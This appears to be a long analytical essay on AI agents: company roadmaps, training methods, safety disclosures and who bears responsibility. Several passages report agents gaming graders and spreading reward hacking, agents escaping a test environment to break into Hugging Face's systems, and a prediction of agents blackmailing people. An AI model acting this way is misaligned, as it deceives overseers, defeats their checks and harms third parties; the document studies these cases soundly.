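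She may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later they chose among moves that the computer suggested. By about 2007, Branwen writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. He also uses Karnofsky's Google Maps example against him, arguing that people want to be at their destination without having driven there, not to get excellent directions.

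Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* describes a subtler temptation. Someone asks a tool AI for the best plan her resources allow. The AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may well be to put it in charge. The plan still takes effect only if she accepts it.

*AGI isn't just a technology* finds it implausible that people will collectively stop short of building full agents, because agents can get things done. This may be right, but it is a prediction about what people will decide. Branwen expects the pressure toward agents to remain, although he allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop their adoption. If he is right, companies still design general agency, and the only argument they lose is that nobody could have done otherwise. The pressure does weaken the premise that each company has a workable alternative, because an alternative is hardly workable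 if nobody buys it.

It also raises the question of how competitors share responsibility. Suppose one company removes the approval step from its agent, and a second follows a month later because customers are leaving. The second has the better excuse, but its release puts pressure on a third company. Each is therefore partly responsible for the pressure it complains about, as are the customers who switched. If all the companies would rather have kept the approval step, they would lose little under a rule that bound them all. A company that blames competition while opposing such a rule has a much weaker case.

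Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, told Robert Wiblin in a July 2025 interview that too many people in AI do not want to slow down, because they don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. If Anthropic withdrew, he said, its competitors would be delighted, and progress would slow only slightly. He acknowledges that he is not neutral, since he works at Anthropic and is married to its president. But if he is right about Anthropic's competitors, they cannot blame the race for their speed, because they would go just as fast without it. He also believes that AI cannot become really safe until every company has to follow the same rules.

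### What follows for the companies that train models

For those who accept the by-product or necessity claim, responsibility comes from training ever more capable models, and how a company describes the product makes little difference. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, argues that engineers grow AI systems rather than craft them, and can't get a docile tool just by wanting one. Soares advises against building systems that can overcome almost any obstacle until somebody knows how to give them the right targets.

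The two claims assign responsibility slightly differently. If agency is a by-product of some kinds of training, developers have to choose training tasks with this in mind and check what the training has produced. They can hardly call the result unforeseeable, because Hubinger and colleagues described the danger in 2019. If hard problems require agency, no training method will avoid it, and a developer trying to solve those problems is in effect trying to build an agent, whether or not it uses the word. A government that wanted to prevent such agents would then have to limit capability.

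Even developing a model that is only a tool may contribute to building agents. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that language models that are largely harmless in themselves will speed things up when agents arrive, because the agents can use the models' planning skill. It suggests that one response might be to speed up work on agents and slow down work on planners, so that agents arrive before the planners become too good. If the argument is right, a developer that trains an excellent planner has done much of the work of building an agent, even if someone else does the rest.

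## What AI companies say they are building, and why

The largest AI companies have announced that they are building agents themselves, and they have given their reasons. OpenAI has also given dates.

### OpenAI's five levels and two dates

OpenAI treats autonomy as part of its goal. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", as Goldman noted in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (2024). In July 2024 the company told its staff about five levels on the way there, which Axios listed in *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024):

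1. Chatbots, which hold a conversation
2. Reasoners, which solve problems as well as people do
3. Agents, which take actions
4. Innovators, which help with invention
5. Organizations, which do the work of a whole organisation

An agent at the third level would act on its user's behalf for several days, according to Quartz. OpenAI's leaders thought their systems were still chatbots, on the verge of becoming reasoners.

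This order fits both views of where agency comes from. OpenAI may have planned to build agents once its models could reason, or it may have expected models that could reason to become agents. Axios pointed out that none of the levels mentions AI acting on its own initiative, so an agent in this scheme presumably carries out tasks that a person gives it.

In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced targets that look much more like a plan. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, although Altman added that it might completely fail to meet these targets. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* described the 2028 system as fully autonomous.

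On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an AI research intern. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) uses "intern" to mean a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every day they worked themselves. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than the staff had worked. The typical researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices customers pay. Altman repeated the announcement at a developer conference on 29 September, as Constantin reported in *We now have an AI research intern* (2026).

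Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI both set this target and judged whether it had met it. Hours of agent time are a poor measure of research, since an agent can run for hours and find nothing. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge the results and found that agents succeeded more often in July than in January. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. The agents also did very little high-level planning. "Intern" therefore seems a fair word for a system that does a lot of the work but makes few of the decisions. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, choose which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a model.

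The 2028 target has become more modest, or at least more carefully worded. In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that by 2028 AI might be doing "a significant fraction" of the company's research alongside its own researchers. In September OpenAI described the future AI researcher as working under human supervision. TechRadar's phrasing may account for some of the difference, but the company now promises human involvement more explicitly than it did at first.

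Altman and Pachocki also want to speed up economic growth and give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". They reject full automation as unfulfilling and dangerous, and say that people should set the direction, make the trade-offs and decide what is worth doing. This leaves open how closely people would supervise the work, since someone could set the direction by approving each experiment or by choosing a research topic in January and reading the results in December.

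### Anthropic's collaborator

Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, published in August 2025, describes a "virtual collaborator" that handles a complex project from start to finish while its user does other things. The company's reason for building agents is that their independent operation "is exactly what makes them valuable". It wants people to keep control mainly when the stakes are high. For example, an agent that finds a firm overspending on software should get approval before it cancels any subscriptions. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can read a user's files but has to ask before it changes them. The user can grant standing permission for routine work.

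By April 2026 Anthropic had reported that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests for approval. Claude Code can now present a whole plan for the user to edit and approve before it starts. Anthropic also trains Claude to stop and ask when an instruction is unclear. On complex tasks Claude checks in about twice as often as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. Relying on Claude to ask makes the agent more convenient, but human oversight then depends partly on the model's own judgement of when a person is needed. Anthropic expects misunderstandings and attacks to become more serious as businesses trust agents with more, and it says its safeguards are not a guarantee.

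Anthropic sets out its larger hopes in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which it uses to train Claude's character. The document suggests that many copies of Claude working autonomously might compress decades of scientific progress into a few years. Askell and colleagues want Claude to act "not as a tool but as a collaborative and active participant" in civilisation. Holden Karnofsky, one of the named authors, had proposed in 2012 that developers build tools instead of agents.

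Anthropic also expects agents to take over much of its own research. In June 2026 its employees Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that Claude was producing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase (Fortune, 2026). They thought this was leading towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors. Clark had already told Axios that he saw a more than 60% chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026). This is a forecast, whereas OpenAI's March 2028 date is a goal, but it means Anthropic can't later claim that the outcome was unforeseeable.

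### Google, Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba

Google introduced Gemini 2.0 in December 2024 as a model for an "agentic era". Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described systems that think several steps ahead and act on a user's behalf under the user's supervision. In May 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, set out a plan for a universal assistant that would act for people on any device. He said its purpose was to take over everyday tasks and dull administration.

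In *Personal Superintelligence*, published in July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said he wanted Meta to give each person a superintelligence to direct towards their own aims. He contrasted this with companies that want to automate all valuable work centrally. He did not say how much the system would do without asking its user.

The clearest dissent came from Mustafa Suleyman at Microsoft AI. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025), he argued against building an unbounded system with a high degree of autonomy. He wrote that nobody has a convincing way to contain or align a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. He therefore wanted very capable AI that works on particular problems within limits, such as a system superhuman at medical diagnosis. This resembles Aguirre's wider version of tool AI, and it comes from a company with strong commercial reasons to sell agents.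 It also undermines any claim that people who run AI companies see no alternative to general agents, though Suleyman still has to show that customers would choose his alternative.

In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described three stages on the way to superintelligence, in which AI first learns from people, then acts autonomously to assist them, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. He expected AI to free people from most of their daily work. As in OpenAI's scheme, agents are an intermediate stage, and people have a smaller role in each successive stage.

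### The case for building agents

Much of the companies' case is that delegating work to an agent would save time for people like the owner preparing for a trade fair. Wealthy people and large firms already delegate, because they can pay for staff. Altman and Pachocki want the same help to reach someone who is trying to understand a medical bill, start a small business or care for an ageing parent. A government that banned general agents would keep this help from people who have never had it.

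Holding back could also delay scientific progress. Askell and colleagues imagine agents running experiments to cure diseases that have afflicted people for thousands of years. If agents could bring a cure forward by ten years, refusing to build them would mean losing the people the cure would have saved in that time. OpenAI applies the argument to safety too. Making AI do what people want is a hard research problem, and the company doubts that its researchers can solve it fast enough without AI's help.

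*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives defence as the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly. AI systems are becoming better than any person at breaking into computers, and some will be in the hands of criminals or out of anyone's control. Defenders will need AI that can secure infrastructure and respond to rogue agents in real time. If a person had to approve each countermeasure, the response would be too slow to stop the attack.

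Finally, if one company stops, others may simply take its place. Askell and colleagues call Anthropic's existence "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier than to leave it to others. Commercial success pays for research on the most advanced models and gives the company some influence over policy and industry norms. Pachocki likewise says OpenAI directs its research towards self-improving AI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. If all of this is right, a careful company that refused to build agents would lose a great deal without making anyone safer.

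Delegation is the best argument for *general* agents, because an owner's errands involve many kinds of task. The defence argument is mostly an argument for fast agents, and an agent that patches software or blocks an intruder can be narrow. Some of the danger also comes from the defenders, since every stronger model gives other companies another reason to build one, and the defenders' own agents can misbehave. Pachocki discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents, which had been trained not to manipulate people, took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of their training.

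The bet assumes that powerful AI is coming "regardless", but the leading companies' own decisions are a large part of why it is coming. None of them would need to make the bet if they all had to follow a common rule, and OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for something like one. Pachocki wants mandatory safety standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing, because otherwise companies will make safety decisions "under competitive and geopolitical pressures" (Anthropic's June post, quoted in Internet Governance Project, 2026).

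Critics doubt the companies' sincerity. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could end humanity and then racing ahead anyway. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, thought the company was promoting an option it did not plan to take, ahead of a stock market flotation. Outlook Business reported both replies. The argument for a common rule could be sound even if Anthropic is insincere. The Internet Governance Project disputes the premise that self-improving software will lead to an all-powerful autonomous system. If it is right, there is less to fear from agents and less need for a careful company to build them first.

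How companies act when restraint would slow their work is better evidence than what they say. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, while it strengthened its security. On 7 August it restricted its Astra model further, after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work OpenAI analysed. But researchers used the machines for other work, and increases for other models offset about 85% of the reduction. OpenAI reported all this itself, which counts in its favour, but its figures also suggest that restricting one model may do little to slow a company down.

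### What developers disclose about the agents they sell

If careful companies should stay in the market, it matters how careful the companies in it are. The best evidence comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which covers 30 general-purpose agents available to the public at the end of 2025: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. The researchers collected what the developers had published and gave them four weeks to correct the information, but did not test the agents.

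| What the researchers found in public | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way for the user to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A reference to an AI safety framework | 15 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not only its model | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 items. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Of the 13 agents that the researchers considered to have frontier levels of autonomy, only four came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A test of the underlying model is a poor substitute, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its scaffold.

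A company that published no document may still have run the test, as Staufer and colleagues acknowledge about the Chinese firms. But customers choosing an agent and courts deciding whether a developer took reasonable care can't give credit for tests they don't know about. The earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found that developers published plenty about what agents could do and little about safety. The new edition uses different criteria, so its counts do not show whether disclosure has improved.

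The Index gives some support to the fear of less careful rivals. Claude Code was the only agent with public information on all eight safety items, while the agents from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, and Manus each had information on one. Of the five agents from companies incorporated in China, only Z.ai's had a published safety framework. But the pattern is not simply national, since Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or third-party testing of Comet, a browser agent from the American company Perplexity. Comet had the highest autonomy in the Index, and users could not easily intervene once it had started.

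The careful companies are also hard to separate from the others, because they do business together. Apart from the Chinese developers, only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their agents on their own models. Nearly all the rest depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini. HubSpot's business agents, for instance, use only OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't foresee everything its customers will do with an agent, and those customers have no way to inspect the model inside it. So having a safety-minded developer at the frontier doesn't keep less forthcoming firms out of the market, and its models may even make their products possible.

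Staufer and colleagues list Microsoft's Copilot Studio among six business platforms whose agents can start work when an email arrives and finish it with nobody involved. Microsoft therefore already sells a good deal of autonomy for ordinary office work, though this doesn't contradict Suleyman, whose limits were for superintelligence. Alibaba's MobileAgent was one of four agents that acted autonomously and had no documented way to stop them.

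### What a roadmap can prove

Companies' roadmaps are partly advertising. OpenAI planned to show its five levels to investors, according to Quartz, and Altman had hedged by saying he might miss his targets. The best evidence of a company's intentions is therefore what it gives up to reach its goal. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but has not made this a priority, because automating AI research seems more urgent. This choice about what to train for makes it difficult to argue that the intern was an accident.

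A company can plan for AI agents that it expects to emerge anyway, so its plans do not show that agency has to be built in deliberately. Finding out whether capable models become agents without being trained for it requires examining the models and how developers train them.

The documents are also good evidence of foresight, at least where they are specific. In 2025 Anthropic described an agent that is asked to organise some files and deletes the ones it takes for duplicates. Anthropic could hardly call such a deletion unforeseeable now, and the obvious precaution is to have the agent ask first. Pachocki predicts that some agents will pursue their own objectives and will trick or blackmail people to get help. This is more alarming but less useful as evidence of foresight, because it gives a developer a strong reason to be careful without identifying which agent will do it, or when.

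The companies' own accounts of how well they can control AI are mostly discouraging. Pachocki writes that AI is "grown more than designed" and that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise OpenAI. OpenAI checks on its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work, and he reports that this is becoming less reliable. He believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI also says it does not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself, which is where its roadmap leads.

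A developer that cannot control what a model learns can still decide whether to train it, what to reward and when to stop. For example, OpenAI had been unable to prevent agents from compromising its research infrastructure, but on 20 July 2026, after discovering the compromise, it temporarily shut down the service it used for training.

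## Evidence on whether agency is trained in or appears unasked

The most direct evidence of where general agency comes from is several developers' published accounts of how they trained their agents. Two Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, give enough detail to follow the process from a large body of text to an agent that can plan a trip.

### How developers make an agent

The first step is pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token, meaning a word or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). At this stage a model can write a plausible itinerary because it has seen many of them, but nobody has rewarded it for organising a trip. People choose what goes into the collection, and some now include examples of software being operated step by step.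 *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) mentions such examples among the model's 45 trillion tokens of pretraining data. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes an extra training stage on agentic data between pretraining and the later steps.

The developer then trains the model on examples of tool use. Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and generated more than 20,000 artificial ones, for uses from financial trading to robot control. It created thousands of imaginary agents and gave each one a set of these tools and tasks with explicit criteria for success. Language models simulated the users, and another program simulated the tools, including cases where a tool only partly worked. Another model judged the attempts, and Moonshot kept only those that met the criteria. Software generated most of this material, but Moonshot's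 staff decided that the model should learn to use unfamiliar tools and designed the system that trained it to do so.

The next step is reinforcement learning, the main part of agentic training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists about 85,000 tasks for this step. In 50,275 of them the model searches the web, in 24,667 it fixes software, and in 5,908 it solves problems by running code. The other 4,417 are more general tasks in 1,827 artificial environments. In one, the model has to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, and the budget for meals on the second day depends on the price of that night's hotel. The model looks up the options with tools that DeepSeek's software wrote for the task. Finding a good plan is hard, but a short program can check one. DeepSeek used more than a tenth as much computing on training after pretraining as on pretraining, which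 suggests that it did not expect agency to appear without this training.

The model makes several attempts at each task, and each attempt earns a reward, R. DeepSeek then works out how much better an attempt did than the others in its group:

A = R − (average R for the group)

Suppose one attempt in four succeeds and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the successful attempt gets A = 0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. Training then makes the steps of the successful attempt more likely and those of the failed attempts less likely. Because the reward depends mostly on the outcome, training reinforces a trick that fools the checker just as it reinforces a sensible second try. If every attempt fails, every A is zero and the model learns nothing. DeepSeek therefore kept only the general tasks its model had solved at least once in 100 attempts.

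By 2026 the process was much larger and more automatic. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek ran millions of simulated computers at once. Employees and outside partners volunteered records of their work with the model, and DeepSeek recreated the situations in which the model had failed so that it could practise them. DeepSeek also trained the model to create its own training tasks, rewarding it for difficult tasks without mistakes. People at DeepSeek still choose what to reward and which weaknesses to work on, though they no longer choose each task.

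The scaffold comes last, and for a modern agent it matters less than the training. DeepSeek ran the same V4.1-Flash model in eight scaffold configurations, and its scores on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, ranged from 65.5% to 74.2%. Whoever sets up the scaffold still decides what the agent can remember, which tools it has, what it may do without asking and how long it can keep going, which was up to 500 rounds in DeepSeek's comparison.

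### What agentic training adds

Kimi's website attributes K2's ability to act to synthetic tool-use data and reinforcement learning. A company has reasons to praise its own methods, so comparisons between models are better evidence. DeepSeek compared two versions of its V3.2 line. Reinforcement learning on a wide range of artificial tasks substantially improved a model's results on three tests of tool use, including one with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. Another version, which had reinforcement learning only on search and programming, did no better on these tests than the model had done without any reinforcement learning. Learning to act in two areas therefore did not make the model a general agent, and it became one only when DeepSeek trained it on varied tasks.

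The three tests used tools that were absent from the model's reinforcement learning, so what it learned from the artificial tasks carried over to new situations. A developer who trains a model on varied tasks gets an agent that can also do things it was never trained to do. That is the purpose of the training, but it also means nobody can list in advance everything the agent will be able to do.

DeepSeek's 2026 results allow a rougher comparison between two models that are about equally good at answering hard questions. V4-Pro, the older model, has about three times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a network) as the newer one.

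| Test | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 92.4% | 90.9% |
| Competition mathematics (MathArena Apex) | 65.3% | 65.6% |
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 62.7% | 74.2% |
| Office work (AutomationBench) | 43.2% | 54.8% |
| Very long tasks at a computer's command line (Terminal-Bench 3.0) | 11.8% | 30.0% |

If agency came with the ability to reason, these two models should be about equally good agents. DeepSeek credits essentially all the gains from its later training to better tasks and environments, because it kept the same training method. But V4.1-Flash also has a new architecture and new pretraining data, and V4-Pro was already an agent, so the table cannot show what a model would do with no agentic training.

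In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with a copy that had gone through agentic reinforcement learning. They put both models in the same situation partway through a task, drew 16 possible next actions from each and scored them. Step by step, the trained copy was slightly worse, choosing better than the original in only 46.8% of situations in a programming task and 42.8% in a simple grid game.

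But when Zhu and colleagues inserted a mistake just before the model's turn, the trained copy chose better in 67.3% of the programming situations and 65.7% of those in the game. It also succeeded more often from the same bad position, in 38.5% of programming attempts and 51.3% of game attempts, compared with 22.9% and 38.6% for the original. When they allowed only a few turns, leaving little time to recover, the trained copy lost most of its advantage.

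So training added persistence, which is close to what Soares means by wanting, but it did not add the individual actions. On a third test, Zhu and colleagues found that the original model would quite plausibly have taken each of the trained copy's actions, but was far less likely to combine them into a successful attempt. This fits a mixed account, in which a model learns most of the actions in pretraining and agentic training makes it keep taking them until the task is done.

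The original Qwen3-4B is an imperfect baseline, however, because it may already have had some agentic training. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) lists Qwen3 among five model families whose technical reports describe synthetic data as central to agentic training. None of the five developers released that data, so this is hard for outsiders to check.

### The chat models of 2023

AutoGPT is the best-known case of an agent that the model's developer had not set out to train. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, a model trained mainly to hold conversations. A user entered a goal, and AutoGPT's code prompted the model to break the goal into steps, choose an action and look at the result before choosing the next. OpenAI only had to sell access to the model for this to work.

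The fact that it worked at all is evidence for the by-product claim, because a model that had learned from text and conversation could already divide up a goal and pick a suitable tool, at least some of the time. But these agents usually got stuck, perhaps because errors compound over many steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will get through 50 steps without a mistake only about 8% of the time. To finish long tasks regularly, it has to notice mistakes and recover from them, and Zhu and colleagues found that agentic training improves this ability.

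The models of 2023 were also worse at almost everything else, so lack of training may not be the whole explanation. Better reasoning helps an agent. When DeepSeek let V3.2 reason before acting, its score on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench rose from 37.1% to 46.4%, and its score on another test of tool use rose from 25.6% to 35.2%. Nobody can now tell how much weak reasoning and lack of training each contributed to GPT-4's failures when it was run in a loop.

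Capability also limits what agentic training can do. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails, so developers need one that already succeeds occasionally. DeepSeek had examples of reasoning without tools and examples of tool use without reasoning, and it first combined them by instructing the model to do both. The model sometimes succeeded, which gave reinforcement learning something to reward. If stronger models succeed more often on their first attempts, turning one into an agent will take less work, and more people will be able to do it. Some of the materials are already public. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) announces the release of a small model with training environments and the software to run them, and reports substantial gains from using them.

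In early 2023, a company that sold access to a chat model could fairly say that AutoGPT's author had made the agent, but a company that has since trained a model on tens of thousands of agentic tasks can't say this, even if someone else supplies the scaffold.

### Planning that nobody programmed

Hubinger and colleagues predicted in 2019 that training might produce a network that searches for plans on its own. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues found one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a box back, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, and planning ahead helps. The network was "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no simulator of the game and no procedure for planning. It learned which moves to make only from rewards.

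Bush and colleagues first checked whether they could read planning-related information, such as the network's future moves, from its internal activity, and then watched plans form there. When they altered these plans, the network's behaviour changed, so the plans were helping to cause its moves. The network's planning resembled a search that works forwards from the current position and backwards from the goal at the same time. It emerged at the point in training when the network also began to play better if given extra time to compute before moving, which is another sign of planning.

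The Sokoban result is strong evidence that a network can learn to plan without anyone programming it to, but much weaker evidence that general agency arises unasked. The network's designers rewarded it for solving puzzles that need planning, so they chose both the goal and a task suited to teaching planning. Even if they didn't expect the way it solved the puzzles, they had set out to build a network that could solve them. The network also could do nothing except play Sokoban.

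Language models are much more general, but most of those that Everitt and colleagues tested with their block-stacking tasks were not fully goal-directed. This counts against the idea that capable models automatically use all their abilities to pursue a goal. But the test only measures how goal-directed a finished model is, so it can't show where the goal-directedness came from. The models are also old by now, and developers have since done far more training on long tasks.

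### Cheating that nobody asked for

The best evidence for unasked behaviour is about specific acts. While training V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek often saw agents try to cheat the programs that graded them, sometimes by exploiting security flaws. Other agents wrecked the simulated computers they were working on, apparently by accident. DeepSeek tightened the restrictions on its agents and began to count a wrecked computer as a failed attempt.

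Cheating can also spread without further training. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Each agent had to write a program and could see some of the tests for it. One test was faulty, so correct code failed it, and the instructions forbade the kind of code that would pass. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

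When working alone, 7% of the agents based on one OpenAI model cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of the agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when given this sentence, while 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated after Vaid removed it.

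Seeing someone else cheat had a larger effect. Of the agents who saw that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted it, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Agents still cheated when earlier cheats had been caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated themselves. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

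Warnings from honest agents could slow this down. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after an honest teammate posted a warning, and 2 after a second. The habit also did not always last. When Vaid gave the large networks a new problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary use. But something similar happened at Google DeepMind with a flaw that nobody had planted to spread. Import AI (2026) describes how 100 agents worked together on 71 open mathematics problems and correctly solved 37 in about an hour. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34. According to *DeepMind's agents cheated.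 Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026), 14% of the agents cheated despite instructions not to, while about a quarter reported the cheating.

These results fit an earlier argument in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025), which reported no experiments. The paper argued that studying models one at a time misses behaviour that arises when agents interact with each other, with people and with their surroundings. A developer who had tested Vaid's first model alone would have expected 7% of agents to cheat. Whoever puts agents into teams can therefore create a risk that the developer's tests would miss.

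The agents' general ability to act was trained in deliberately. Their developers had trained them to work through many steps until the result passed a check, and a model that could not do this would have had no use for the cheat. The developers wanted the persistence but not the cheating. The same distinction applies to the compromise of OpenAI's research infrastructure in July 2026. Nobody at the company had asked for it, but the company had spent years making agents that could complete tasks on computers.

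Developers may have been able to make an act less likely even if nobody designed it. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain why it behaved differently. But Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking of models is not settled. Developers also know that cheating is likely, though they could not have predicted each trick. DeepSeek has an AI inspector look for ways to cheat in each programming task before using it, and Moonshot built a check for models that falsely claim to have followed instructions.

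### The experiment that would separate the two views

Companies usually improve their models' reasoning and their agentic training together, so their results can't show the effect of either alone. A cleaner experiment would pretrain a model on text that excludes records of AI agents and tool use. One copy would then get reinforcement learning only on questions that need a single answer, such as math and science problems. A second copy would also get agentic training. Researchers would put both copies into the same scaffold, give them tasks of increasing length and insert mistakes along the way. They would then repeat the experiment with larger and more capable models.

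One test is to compare two copies of a model, only one of which has had agentic training. If general agency has to be trained in, the copy without that training should keep getting stuck on long tasks however well it reasons. If agency is a by-product of capability, the gap between the copies should shrink as models improve, until the copy without agentic training needs only a scaffold to act as an agent. A licence for agentic training would then miss some of the most capable agents. If the gap stayed wide, the licence would cover nearly all of them.

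The researchers would have to measure more than task completion. Boddy and Joseph (2025) point out in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* that most tests of agents don't separate intelligence from agency, because a clever system and a persistent one can both score well. They propose measuring separately how far a system pursues a goal despite obstacles, how far it proceeds without checking with anyone, and how rigidly it keeps to its own preferences across tasks. The experiment could record, for instance, how often each copy tries again after a failure and whether it stops when its user cancels the job. The second measure matters because a model that keeps working on a cancelled trip has a problem that persistence alone doesn't explain.

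DeepSeek has already made something close to the first copy. It trained Speciale, an experimental version of V3.2, with reinforcement learning only on reasoning. Speciale reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with 35 points out of 42, but DeepSeek published no scores for it as an agent. Putting it in a scaffold would be a useful first test, though any agents' work in its pretraining text would confound the result. Such text is getting harder to exclude as developers add more of it to training data and agents write more of the web.

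Even a clean result would not refute the necessity claim. Soares expects a model without persistence to fail at long projects, so he would not be surprised if the first copy got stuck. To test his view, researchers would have to give that copy a problem he and Yudkowsky think needs an agent, such as curing ageing, and let people carry out the experiments it suggested. If they succeeded, the model would have helped solve the problem with people supplying the persistence.

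## Who is to blame when an agent does what nobody asked

Developers train agents to keep going until a task is done, but they do not choose everything an agent does on the way. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Some of them got out of the test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. Nobody had told them to. Some philosophers would see a responsibility gap here.

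### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias gave the responsibility gap its name in a 2004 paper. Spelled out in steps, his argument runs roughly like this:

1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. A learning machine follows rules that nobody wrote and that can change while it operates.
3. Its makers and operators therefore cannot control or foresee some of the things it does.
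4. The machine cannot deserve blame either.
5. So nobody deserves blame for the harm those acts cause.

Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). In his example, an aircraft that picks its own targets bombs soldiers who are surrendering. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose badly, the officer who launched it did not choose the target, and punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow took this as a reason not to use such weapons at all, because he thought a war can be just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it. A developer that cites the responsibility gap in its own defence therefore has to explain why it ran a machine for which nobody could answer.

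A responsibility gap can look very similar to an older problem, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson described in 1980 as "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. For example, one engineer notices a crack in a bridge, another signs the inspection form, and a third cuts the repair budget. If the bridge collapses, each can truthfully say that they did not know enough, or lacked the authority, to prevent it. But they had the knowledge and authority between them, and an organisation can bring these together by deciding who must report to whom and who can close the bridge, whereas no reorganisation would close a true responsibility gap.

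### Replies to the argument

A common reply traces blame back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to steer by the time he hits someone, but people blame him because he chose to drink before driving. A developer may likewise have no control over an agent's individual acts, but it decides whether to train the agent, how to test it and when to release it. This reasoning works only if the person could see the risk when they made the earlier choice. If somebody spiked the driver's drink, he isn't to blame, because he couldn't have known he was risking a crash.

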